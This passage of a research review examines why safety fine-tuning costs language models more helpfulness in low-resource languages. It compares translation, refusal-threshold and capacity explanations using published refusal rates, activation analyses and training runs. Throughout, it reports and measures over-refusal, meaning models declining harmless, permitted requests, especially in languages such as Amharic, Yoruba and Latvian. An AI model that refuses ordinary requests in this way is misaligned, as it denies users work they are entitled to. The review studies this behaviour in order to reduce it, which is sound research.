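Üstün and colleagues asked the same annotators to flag any test prompt that translation had made harmless, and they flagged none. This is some evidence against the translation problem, but the annotators worked only in English, Arabic and Hindi, on prompts that Google had translated. It doesn't show that the training prompts, which NLLB translated into dozens of smaller languages, kept their meaning. Nobody tested whether Aya Safe refuses harmless requests in Zulu, which is the problem that mistranslated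 training prompts would cause.

### More safety data, less useful answers

An earlier experiment varied the share of safety data directly. In 2023, Deng and colleagues proposed Self-Defence, a method in which a model generates its own safety training data. They gave ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) some English examples and had it write 15 unsafe requests with suitable answers and 35 ordinary requests with helpful ones. ChatGPT then translated all 50 pairs into nine languages, which made 500 pairs with the English originals. After fine-tuning on these pairs, its rate of unsafe answers to the MultiJail prompts, averaged over the nine languages, fell from 10.19% to 3.95%.

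Next, the researchers changed the proportion of unsafe requests in the training data. They measured usefulness as average accuracy on the sentence-comparison test XNLI and the common-sense test X-CSQA.

| Safety examples in the training data | Safe answers | XNLI | X-CSQA | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.67 | 40.00 | 53.33 | 46.67 |
| 30% | 63.50 | 40.00 | 42.78 | 41.39 |
| 70% | 82.17 | 31.67 | 50.00 | 40.83 |
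| 100% | 90.67 | 23.33 | 47.22 | 35.28 |

Usefulness, measured by two tests, fell by 11.39 points. Each test score is based on 180 questions and has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the X-CSQA decline from 53.33 to 47.22 could be noise. The XNLI decline is too large to be noise, and the final score is well below the 33% expected from guessing. This suggests that the model often stopped giving usable answers, though Deng and colleagues didn't report what it wrote instead.

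The experiment can't show whether low-resource languages lost more helpfulness, because Deng and colleagues pooled the results for all languages. With only 30 questions per language in each test, separate scores would have been very noisy. Raising the share of safety examples also lowered the share of ordinary ones, so the decline may come from training on too many refusals, too few helpful answers or both.

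Deng and colleagues attributed the decline to the refusals, most of which gave only a brief reason. They proposed fuller answers that explain why a request is unsafe and try to talk the user out of it.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) have since tested a closely related idea in English. They rewrote safety answers in several styles, fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and measured how often each model answered XSTest's harmless prompts.

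| Safety answers in the training data | Llama-3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal followed by an explanation | 39% | 49% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 56% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 75% |
| Explanation only, naming what the user asked for | 80% | 83% |

Models trained on a stock refusal plus an explanation answered fewer harmless prompts than models trained on the stock refusal alone. Dropping the stock phrase and training on the explanation alone did help. Kim and Kim conclude that a fixed opening such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that" leads a model to associate refusal with surface features of a prompt, such as the word "shoot", instead of its meaning. Dropping the phrase also made the models slightly less safe. On one of the two sets of harmful prompts, Llama complied with 6% when trained on explanations alone and 2% when trained on a refusal plus an explanation.

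This suggests how repetitive refusals might do more damage in low-resource languages, where a weakly pretrained model can rely on little but surface features, although Kim and Kim tested only English. Their other results are evidence against repetitive refusals as the cause of the losses that Üstün and Deng measured. Average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly varied with the style of refusal, ranging only from 53.25 to 54.08 for Llama. Repetitive refusals thus explain over-refusal better than they explain a decline in general ability.

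### Translated data against native data

If translation causes the extra loss, safety data written by native speakers should reduce helpfulness less than a translated set of the same size. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one on each kind of data, and comparing their answers to harmless questions. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this in a low-resource language. Zhang and colleagues note the more basic obstacle that no existing safety benchmark is natively written, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous prompts.

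Azime and colleagues come closest with the training data in AfriGuard. They had a model, Grok 3, write situations in English that were specific to each country, and native speakers checked that these were plausible. For each situation, Grok 3 then wrote two harmless prompts with helpful answers and two harmful prompts with reasoned refusals. They used Google to translate everything into ten African languages, and native speakers corrected the wording and checked that each prompt was still harmful or harmless as intended. The training data has about 950 to 980 prompts per language, roughly half of them harmless.

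This removes most of the faults described above, and fine-tuning on the data substantially improved overall safety. That result doesn't show how much the corrections contributed, but training another copy of the model on Google's uncorrected output would. Azime and colleagues' data would suit that test well. Neuwinger and colleagues also pair harmful prompts with harmless ones, using templates in 60 languages.

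Indirect comparisons are inconclusive. Oppong and colleagues found that literal translations and culturally adapted prompts produced nearly the same activations, but they didn't train on either. Hawkins and colleagues did train on translated data, but all of it was harmless. They fine-tuned small models on 1,000 examples, translated into eight languages, and measured how well each model then predicted ordinary text in the language it was fine-tuned on. Irish, one of the two languages with the worst translations, was the only one with consistently large changes. The Gemma and Qwen models became better at predicting Irish text, while the Llama models became worse. Imperfect translations can therefore improve or damage a model's command of a language, depending on the model.

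Zhang and colleagues provide the main evidence against a large role for translation. They examined 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages and estimated how much harder it was for a model to answer each prompt safely in a given language than in English, after allowing for the model's overall safety and the general difficulty of the language. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation, though severe mistranslations mattered in a few extreme cases. But the study concerns how errors in test prompts affect safety. Translation errors in training data could still reduce helpfulness, because they change the model rather than a single answer.

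Correct translations may not be enough for small models either. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of harmful requests in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. If a model misses the goal of a request, training it on a perfect translation of "hot-wire a car" may have much the same effect as training it on "warm a car". Larger models identified 60.1% to 94.7% of the goals in those languages, so they stand to gain more from better data.

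## The explanation from refusal thresholds fitted to English

Under the threshold explanation, the fault lies in how a model uses what it has computed about a prompt to decide whether to refuse, rather than in badly translated training examples. The refusal threshold is the level of the model's internal harmfulness signal above which it refuses. This threshold results from safety fine-tuning, and since most safety examples are in English, it suits the signal that English prompts produce.

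On this view, the model can separate harmful requests from harmless ones in a low-resource language, but its harmfulness signal is generally higher or lower than in English, so a threshold fitted to English makes it refuse the wrong requests. Yoon and colleagues lean toward this view when they call much of the lost helpfulness "collateral damage" from safety recipes designed mainly around English. If they are right, developers could recover much of that helpfulness by adjusting the threshold for each language, without more pretraining text or a larger model.

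### Shifted signals and overlapping signals

Suppose a model gives every prompt a harmfulness score and refuses those that score above a threshold. In English, harmless prompts' scores are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmful prompts' scores have the same spread but an average of 3. With a threshold of 1.72, the model refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the harmless ones.

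The table uses invented numbers to illustrate what happens in languages where the scores are distributed differently than in English. A real model's scores need not follow a bell curve.

| Scores in the language | Average, harmless | Average, harmful | Threshold | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 3 | 1.72 | 90% | 4% |
| Both groups 1 lower | −1 | 2 | 1.72 | 61% | 0.3% |
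| Both groups 1 lower, threshold adjusted | −1 | 2 | 0.72 | 90% | 4% |
| Both groups 1 higher | 1 | 4 | 1.72 | 99% | 24% |
| Groups closer together | 0 | 1.5 | 1.72 | 41% | 4% |
| Groups closer together, threshold adjusted | 0 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 90% | 41% |

A developer can easily correct a shift using few examples. If both groups of scores run 1 lower than in English, lowering the threshold by 1 restores the English result exactly. When the shift is estimated from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, the average score of each group has a standard error of about 0.18. A threshold that is too low by that much refuses 93% of harmful prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

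Changing the threshold cannot restore lost separation between harmful and harmless prompts. When the two groups are only 1.5 standard deviations apart, a threshold that refuses 90% of harmful prompts also refuses 41% of harmless ones, while a threshold that refuses only 4% of harmless prompts lets most harmful ones through. Reaching the same level of safety as in English therefore means losing far more helpfulness. If the developer leaves the threshold unchanged, that extra loss does not appear, but the language has weaker protection.

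If scores are lower than in English, the model refuses fewer harmless requests, which would produce a negative cost gap like the one in Qwen3. Safety fine-tuning can reduce helpfulness more than in English through refusals only if scores are higher or the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap more.

Researchers often measure separation with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful prompts refused against the share of harmless prompts refused at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A separation of 3 corresponds to an AUC of 0.98, and a separation of 1.5 to about 0.86. Even at an AUC of 0.86, the model in the example has to refuse 41% of harmless prompts to catch 90% of harmful ones.

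### Refusals in 23 languages

The main evidence for the threshold explanation comes from Aziz and colleagues, who tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones, where they also refused 9.8% of harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues call the failure selective because the models often answer harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering harmless ones.

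However, the refusal rate for harmless prompts averaged about 1% in high-resource languages and was roughly nine times as high in low-resource languages. A pure downward shift would have pushed the low-resource rate towards zero. A rate near 10% is more striking because these prompts were ordinary instructions that did not resemble harmful requests.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a standard method for estimating separation from refusal rates alone:

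separation = z(share of harmful prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. In the English example, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(4.3%) is −1.72, which gives a separation of 3. The last two columns below show the formula's results for each model's averages.

| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, high-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource | Separation, high-resource | Separation, low-resource |
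|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 0.9% | 13.5% | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 0.6% | 5.9% | 3.5 | 1.1 |

The same method gives the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the two groups. In each model, that distance was only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations larger in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, while the separation was 1.9 to 2.9 standard deviations smaller. Taken at face value, the refusals are evidence of lost separation much more than of a misplaced threshold.

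Results vary widely between languages. Gemma-2 in Swahili looks most like a downward shift, since it refused fewer harmful prompts than in English (86.2% against 97.9%) and fewer harmless ones (1.0% against 2.0%). Qwen2.5 in Amharic refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse harmful prompts than harmless ones.

These figures depend on an automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, that tends to count answers as refusals when they aren't. Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of its verdicts in low-resource languages, and they disagreed with 45. In 32 of those, the judge had wrongly counted an answer as a refusal, an error rate of 6.8% among the 473 answers that were not refusals. The same error rate on harmless prompts would account for all of Llama's harmless refusals in low-resource languages, nearly two thirds of Gemma's and almost half of Qwen's.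 Llama's shift could then be purely downward. Another automatic judge, Qwen3Guard, instead found 3 to 12 points more harmless refusals than GPT-4o-mini, averaged over four of the low-resource languages. The difference between the judges' results is about as large as the quantity they are measuring, so the rise in harmless refusals is well supported only for Qwen2.5.

### Does the harmfulness signal survive?

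Aziz and colleagues also measured the signal inside the models, a measurement that doesn't depend on a judge. They derived a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages, much as Oppong and colleagues derived theirs from English, and scored every prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. The scores separated harmful from harmless prompts in every language. Most AUCs were above 0.85, including in some languages where the model refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts.

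Harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores on average, and Qwen2.5 needed a larger artificial boost to the signal in those languages before its refusals peaked. Both findings fit a threshold that is too high for these languages. But the scores have only shifted if those of harmless prompts fell by the same amount. If they fell by less, the two groups have also moved closer together. Aziz and colleagues do not say how much the harmless scores fell.

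Even so, an AUC above 0.85 means that Qwen2.5 has more information about harm than it uses. The separation of 0.5 in its refusals corresponds to an AUC of only 0.65. Adjusting a threshold can't by itself explain that difference, because it doesn't change the separation of the underlying scores. Something between the signal and the refusal must also be losing information.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for that step in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the main Indian languages. They gave it malicious prompts, each paired with a harmless twin, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Halfway through the model, the harmfulness directions in English and the Indian languages were nearly parallel (cosine similarity of about 0.90). The change in activations that accompanied an actual refusal appeared much later and was almost unrelated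 to the harmfulness direction.

When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harmfulness signal at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the malicious prompts in Indian languages that it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. This is close to what the threshold explanation predicts, that a correction can make the model refuse more harmful prompts while refusing few harmless ones. They conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm.

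Their own measurements show that harm detection still worked in the Indian languages, but less well than in English. The distance between the average activations of malicious and harmless prompts was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, so the two groups overlap more in those languages unless the activations were also less spread out. A classifier trained to detect harm from the activations was also about 7 points less accurate in the Indian languages.

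*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that refusal directions taken from languages with good or partial safety behaviour worked broadly in other languages. Directions from languages where the model rarely behaves safely did not reliably change refusals in any language. How closely two directions align was a poor guide to whether one would work in another language. So a correction borrowed from English could still work in the four African languages where Oppong and colleagues measured weak refusal signals.

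### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Over-refusal concerns harmless requests that look harmful, but the harmless prompts in the study by Aziz and colleagues did not look harmful. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested what difference this makes. They trained a classifier on English activations and applied it to nine other languages in Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, an open multilingual model from Cohere.

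In the easy version of the test, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Aziz and colleagues drew their prompts largely from the same collections. In the hard version, both kinds came from XSTest, so their wording was similar. The easy version contains clues unrelated to harm. A classifier given only each prompt's length reached an AUC of 0.69 on the easy version and 0.53 on the hard one.

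The table gives results for Qwen2.5. The last column uses the hard AUC to estimate the share of harmless prompts refused when 90% of harmful prompts are caught, assuming bell curves of equal spread as in the example above.

| Language | AUC, easy prompts | AUC, hard prompts | Hard harmless prompts refused to catch 90% of harmful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.5% |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 5% |
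| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 21% |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 56% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 86% |

Telugu was about as bad as Swahili, and the results for Aya Expanse were similar. The signal had therefore lost separation on the hard prompts in the three low-resource languages. Balani and Panda argue that the few-example correction can improve refusals even when the signal is weak, so its success doesn't prove that the signal is intact.

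They may be overstating the damage. They trained their classifier only on English, at the layer that worked best for English, so a low AUC in Amharic shows that an English-trained classifier fails there. The model might still separate the prompts along some other direction. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) trained a classifier in each language on closely matched prompts. It found AUCs of at least 0.85 in Swahili and Hindi, where the signal often stayed below the refusal threshold, but results near chance in the later layers in Yoruba and Zulu.

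Translation is another weakness. XSTest relies on double meanings, and Balani and Panda translated it with a small version of NLLB, which could turn a harmless prompt into a violent one by picking the literal sense. To check for this, they translated the prompts back into English and measured the character overlap with the originals. Overlap was nearly equal for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This suggests that translation is not the whole cause, although character overlap is a crude test of whether a double meaning survived.

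How a model splits words into tokens may also contribute. Qwen2.5 used 8.2 tokens per English word for Telugu and 1.1 for Chinese. Once Balani and Panda allowed for this, the amount of text in a language no longer predicted the loss reliably. But Hindi lost much less than Amharic despite a similar token count, so tokenisation can't be the only factor. Nine languages are too few to separate the effect of tokenisation from that of the amount of text.

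### Recalibrating with a few examples

If much of the problem is a shift, a few labelled examples should fix it. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier on the harmfulness signal from the high-resource languages and set its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. During generation, their method strengthens the signal when the classifier labels a prompt harmful and makes a refusal less likely when it labels the prompt harmless, without changing the model's parameters.

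They scored the result by selectivity, the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. Their method averaged 54.5 across the three models and six low-resource languages. Two earlier methods set up with the same examples, CAST and AdaSteer, averaged 33.6 and 6.8. The unmodified models scored about 34, so CAST did not improve on them. AdaSteer scored about 29 with the training data its developers had released, so its 6.8 is partly due to how Aziz and colleagues adapted it.

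| Model | Harmful refused, before | Harmful refused, after | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 6.5% |

The threshold explanation fits Gemma-2 best. The model's refusals of harmful prompts rose by 20 percentage points, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose by about one. When the method used examples only from high-resource languages, with none from the target language, it cut Gemma-2's refusals of harmless prompts from 10.1% to 8.7% and raised its refusals of harmful prompts to 84.3%.

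Qwen2.5 lost more helpfulness. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by 6.7 points, and in Yoruba it ended up refusing 48.6% of them. Its main difficulty was linking the signal to refusal, which no threshold can fix. The classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% of the harmful prompts that the model still answered, but strengthening the signal had not been enough to make it refuse them. In Amharic, the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful prompts but the model refused only 32.2%.

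Llama needed the target-language examples, because the version modified without them scored worse than the unmodified model. Even with them, it answered more than half of the harmful prompts. Half of these failures occurred because the classifier mislabelled the prompt, and the other half because strengthening the signal did not produce a refusal.

For Gemma, 93.7% of the remaining failures were classifier errors. Aziz and colleagues write that adjusting the threshold would address most of them, but that doesn't follow. The classifier's threshold was already set with examples from the language, so many of the errors could come from overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold further would catch more harmful prompts, but the model would also refuse more harmless ones.

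Aziz and colleagues report that their method preserves general ability because scores on Global MMLU hardly changed. But before recalibration, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 scored between 23.0% and 28.9% in the four low-resource languages tested, and guessing gives about 25%, so the test could hardly detect a loss of ability in those languages. The test also contains no requests that a model might wrongly refuse. Nobody has checked whether recalibration makes answers to harmless requests in these languages less useful.

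A few dozen examples may also be too few for a dependable product. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) set a separate threshold for each language in ordinary text classifiers that pass uncertain cases on. With 20 labelled examples per language, the system met its 90% reliability target on average, but its results varied between sets of examples with a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard deviation fell to about 3 points with 100 examples and 2 points with 200. The paper recommends 100 to 200 examples per language.

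The examples must also resemble what users send. When the researchers set thresholds on one official split of a sentiment dataset and tested them on another, reliability in Moroccan Arabic fell to 79.8%. Refusal thresholds set on translated benchmark prompts could fail in the same way on real requests in Hausa or Khmer. Still, collecting 200 labelled prompts is far less work than collecting pretraining text.

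### What the signal does where the cost is highest

Aziz and colleagues tested only finished models, so their refusal rates on harmless prompts don't measure the helpfulness lost to safety fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues measured that loss, and their data can be used to check whether the extra refusals outside English look like a shift or an overlap. The table compares refusals of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard with unsafe answers to the harmful prompts in MultiJail, for the two families with a clear positive cost gap.

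| Language | Gemma-3, harmless refused | Gemma-3, unsafe answers | Qwen2.5, harmless refused | Qwen2.5, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22% | 5.4% | 12% | 6.7% |
| Chinese | 37% | 7.9% | 25% | 4.4% |
| Vietnamese | 53% | 8.3% | 26% | 9.2% |
| Arabic | 46% | 8.3% | 25% | 3.2% |
| Korean | 33% | 5.7% | 25% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 41% | 3.5% | 16% | 3.2% |

If scores were simply higher than in English, the model would refuse more harmless prompts and give fewer unsafe answers. Both models show this pattern in Thai, and Qwen2.5 also shows it in Chinese and Arabic. Raising the threshold in those languages should recover helpfulness and still leave the model about as safe as it is in English.

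Gemma-3 refused far more harmless prompts in Vietnamese, Arabic and Chinese than in English and also gave slightly more unsafe answers, which points to overlap. Qwen2.5's results in Vietnamese also point to overlap. In these cases, moving the threshold would only exchange one kind of error for the other. The differences from English in unsafe answers are small, at most 11 prompts out of 315, so the classification of any single language is uncertain. The differences in harmless refusals are mostly much too large to be noise.

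The signal does not necessarily track the amount of text in a language. Llama-3.3 refused 33% of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts in French, 10% in English and 7% in Thai. French is one of the best-covered languages on the web, so weak pretraining probably doesn't explain its high rate. A threshold fitted to English could, but the study did not measure unsafe answers in French. Those would show whether the signal is higher for French prompts in general or overlaps between harmful and harmless ones.

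### Thinner answers without a refusal

A refusal threshold determines whether a model answers, but it does not directly affect the quality of the answers the model gives. Refusals explain only part of the extra loss that Yoon and colleagues measured outside English. Recalibrating the threshold would not reduce the rest, such as Gemma-3's extra loss in Korean on XSTest.

The threshold explanation could account for thinner answers if the harmfulness signal also had gradual effects, so that a prompt just below the threshold got a vaguer or more cautious answer than one far below it. The gap between languages shrank on ordinary requests, which should produce a weak signal, and this is compatible with gradual effects. But about a third of Gemma-3's gap remained on those requests, even though they should be far below the threshold.

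None of these studies tested for a gradual effect. A researcher could score harmless prompts on the internal signal in each language and have native speakers rate the answers that were not refusals. If the ratings fell as the score approached the threshold, and fell at lower scores in Korean than in English, an English-fitted mechanism would explain the thinner answers as well as the refusals. If the ratings were lower in Korean at every score, the cause would be something else, such as the model's limited ability to write a full answer in Korean or the Korean examples it was trained on.

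## Tests with the same safety data in each language and two model sizes

The four explanations do not all predict the same result when every language gets the same number of safety examples. If weak pretraining is the cause, low-resource languages should still lose more helpfulness, because equal safety data can't make up for missing pretraining text. If the cause is that languages share too little model capacity, the extra loss should be much smaller in the larger model. If the cause is badly translated data or a refusal threshold fitted to English, safety data written in each language should remove most of the extra loss.

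Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing these predictions. With the same amount of safety data in each language, low-resource languages lost more helpfulness, but only on open-ended writing, and the gap was not consistently smaller in the larger model.

### The RefusEU training runs

The team used 1,400 harmful prompts per language from RefusEU for testing and 2,889 triples per language for training. They started from an 8B and a 70B Llama model whose refusals had been removed, so that nearly all refusals in the trained models would come from the new training. They then ran DPO on each model with each of four language mixtures.

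| Mixture | Languages | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | All 12 | 34,668 |
| High-resource only | English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese | 17,334 |
| English only | English | 2,889 |
| No English | The other 11 | 31,779 |

The low-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Safety training that has no effect doesn't reduce helpfulness, so the first thing to check is whether the models learned to refuse. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that still got a harmful answer.

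| Training | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| Balanced | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| High-resource only | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| No English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

The safety training had an effect in every test. After training on English examples alone, the 70B model gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts, compared with 1.5% after training on balanced data. The threshold explanation predicts this, since refusals learned from English should fit other languages poorly until the model sees examples in them. In the 8B model, however, English-only data protected the low-resource languages better than balanced data did, although Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced data gave the lowest rates of harmful answers at both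 sizes.

They also trained separate 8B models on one language each. Training in Latvian alone cut the rate of harmful answers in Latvian from 53.9% to 8.1%, whereas training in Kamba did not change the harmful rate in Kamba in Shen and colleagues' experiment. Whatever prevented this improvement in Kamba does not apply to a language with as much text as Latvian.

### Knowledge scores barely moved

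On Global MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, balanced data cost very little.

| Model | Languages | Before | After balanced data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | High-resource | 56.56 | 56.28 | 0.28 |
| 8B | Low-resource | 46.51 | 46.16 | 0.35 |
| 70B | High-resource | 76.37 | 76.20 | 0.17 |
| 70B | Low-resource | 68.53 | 68.19 | 0.34 |

Low-resource languages lost more helpfulness than higher-resource languages at both model sizes, by 0.07 points at 8B and 0.17 at 70B. Compared with English alone, which lost 0.13 points at 8B and gained 0.01 at 70B, the gap was 0.22 points at 8B and 0.35 at 70B. Both gaps were wider in the larger model, whereas the capacity explanation predicts that they should narrow with size.

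I wouldn't put much weight on these results, because the test covers only three of the six low-resource languages (Polish, Czech and Lithuanian). At 70B, the average depends mostly on Lithuanian, which lost 0.74 points, while Polish lost 0.12 and Czech 0.16. At 8B, Portuguese lost more than Lithuanian. All these differences are within the range that Lambert reports for repeated runs of the same evaluation.

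### Open-ended answers got worse

To test writing, the team wrote 50 harmless prompts per language that asked the model to rephrase something, give an opinion or compose a polite request in no more than four sentences. Another model, gpt-oss-120B, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for fluency (whether it reads like natural, well-formed text in the language) and correctness (whether it does what the prompt asked). These are the average correctness scores.

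| Training | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.76 | 2.05 | 4.53 | 4.15 |
| Balanced | 3.64 | 1.71 | 4.32 | 3.31 |
| High-resource only | 3.32 | 1.59 | 3.95 | 3.55 |
| English only | 3.95 | 1.14 | 4.72 | 3.48 |
| No English | 3.52 | 1.63 | 4.17 | 3.71 |

With balanced data, the 8B model lost 0.12 helpfulness points in high-resource languages and 0.34 in low-resource ones. The 70B model lost 0.20 and 0.84, respectively. This is the experiment's clearest sign that equal data does not produce equal losses. The weak-pretraining and capacity explanations both predicted a gap, but the capacity explanation also predicted a smaller gap in the larger model, where the gap was larger.

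The minimum score of 1 partly obscures the 8B model's loss in low-resource languages. The model averaged only 2.05 in those languages before training, so it had about one point to lose. It lost 32% of that, while the 70B model lost 27% of the 3.15 points it had above the minimum. In high-resource languages, the 8B model lost about 5% of its points above the minimum and the 70B model about 6%. By this measure, the gap between low- and high-resource languages is a little smaller at 70B but still large.

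The 70B model lost helpfulness mainly in Latvian (1.46 points), Lithuanian (1.28) and Slovenian (1.06). The Polish score fell by 0.30, about the same as English (0.32). If single scores have a standard deviation of about 1 point, the difference between two averages of 50 scores each has a standard error of 0.2, so the Latvian drop is much too large to be noise, but the Polish drop could be.

English-only training slightly raised correctness in the high-resource group as a whole but lowered it sharply in low-resource languages, by 0.91 points at 8B and 0.68 at 70B. The cost gap, which this report measures against English, was about 0.6 at 8B but close to zero at 70B, because English itself lost 0.65 points in that run.

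Fluency, by contrast, rose at 70B with balanced data, from 4.36 to 4.90 in high-resource languages and from 4.01 to 4.11 in low-resource ones. (The published low-resource average is 4.46, which fits the scores for the six languages only if the Slovak score, printed as 2.46, should be 4.46.) In Latvian, fluency rose from 3.70 to 4.03, but correctness fell from 4.04 to 2.58, meaning the trained model's answers did less of what the user had asked.

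A well-written refusal of a harmless request would score like that. RefusEU contains no harmless requests, so some over-refusal would be unsurprising. But the team did not count refusals on these prompts, so the cause of the drop is unknown.

The 8B figures need more caution. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that 8B training reduced fluency more in low-resource languages, but in their table fluency in those languages rises from 2.04 to about 2.46 with three of the four training mixtures and falls, to 1.09, only with the mixture that left out English. The starting scores for the six low-resource languages are also identical in the fluency and correctness tables, almost certainly because of a copying error in one of them. If the fluency scores are wrong, the claim about fluency may be right. If the correctness scores are wrong, the 8B loss of 0.34 is unreliable. Some of the 8B averages, such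 as 4.67, also cannot be the mean of 50 whole-number scores and look like means of 30. The 70B correctness scores before and after balanced training have neither problem.

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), a survey of multilingual testing, warns that models used as judges may share the language gaps of the models they score. A judge that often misreads Latvian could exaggerate or hide a loss of helpfulness, though one that is equally harsh on Latvian before and after training would not create a false loss.

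### Why a multiple-choice test can miss the loss

Global MMLU only requires a model to pick one of four options, so it doesn't measure whether the model writes clumsy Lithuanian, switches to English halfway through an answer or leaves out half of what the user wanted. *The Art of Asking* (2025), a study of multilingual training data, separates such tests from tests that score a whole generated answer, and notes earlier evidence that multiple-choice results poorly predict how well a model generates text.

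These tests mostly measure knowledge. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) examined errors on two common types of multilingual benchmark, mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions, and traced them to gaps in reasoning and factual recall rather than failures to understand the language. Safety fine-tuning is unlikely to erase many facts, so it isn't surprising when a knowledge test shows no damage. Yet such tests dominate, at least for European languages, where *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) found that most of the benchmarks it reviewed were multiple-choice and tested understanding rather than generation.

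In an experiment on Korean, *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) used preference training to stop models from mixing other languages into their answers. The training substantially improved how the models wrote, but their scores on a Korean multiple-choice test did not change significantly. Such a test could miss a deterioration in writing just as easily.

RefusEU also found a loss in helpfulness that its knowledge test, Global MMLU, largely missed. The 70B model's Lithuanian knowledge score fell by about 1% of its value, while its correctness score for written answers fell by almost a third. Correctness fell most in Latvian, Lithuanian and Slovenian, and Global MMLU covers only Lithuanian of the three.

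Ordinary open-ended prompts rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour, so Yoon and colleagues attribute any loss of helpfulness on them to general side effects of the training, such as forgetting. RefusEU's 50 prompts are of this kind, so they may understate how much helpfulness users lose on requests that sound sensitive.

### Answers in the wrong language

A model can also fail a user by answering in English. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that, in a sample of Chinese answers, a Cohere model tended to switch to English when it was choosing between several likely next tokens (3.6 on average, against 1.6 elsewhere). If one of those tokens is an English word, the model has a fair chance of picking it.

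Fine-tuning data affects how often a model answers wholly in the user's language. When Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on English data alone, the share of such answers fell from 86.2% to 77.8%, and English preference training lowered it further, to 74.3%. Fine-tuning on a mixture of 90% English and 10% multilingual data raised it to 98.3%.

Krasnodębska and colleagues checked which language the models used to answer harmful test prompts. The 70B model almost always answered in the user's language, whatever the training mixture. The exception was Italian after balanced training, where 86.1% of its answers were in Italian. The 8B model often failed to answer in the user's language.

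| Training of the 8B model | Right language, high-resource (%) | Right language, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 84.4 |
| Balanced | 66.7 | 70.3 |
| High-resource only | 92.4 | 69.3 |
| English only | 87.2 | 49.1 |
| No English | 76.3 | 63.9 |

The last two low-resource figures are averages of the scores for single languages, which the published averages (47.3 and 69.9) do not match.

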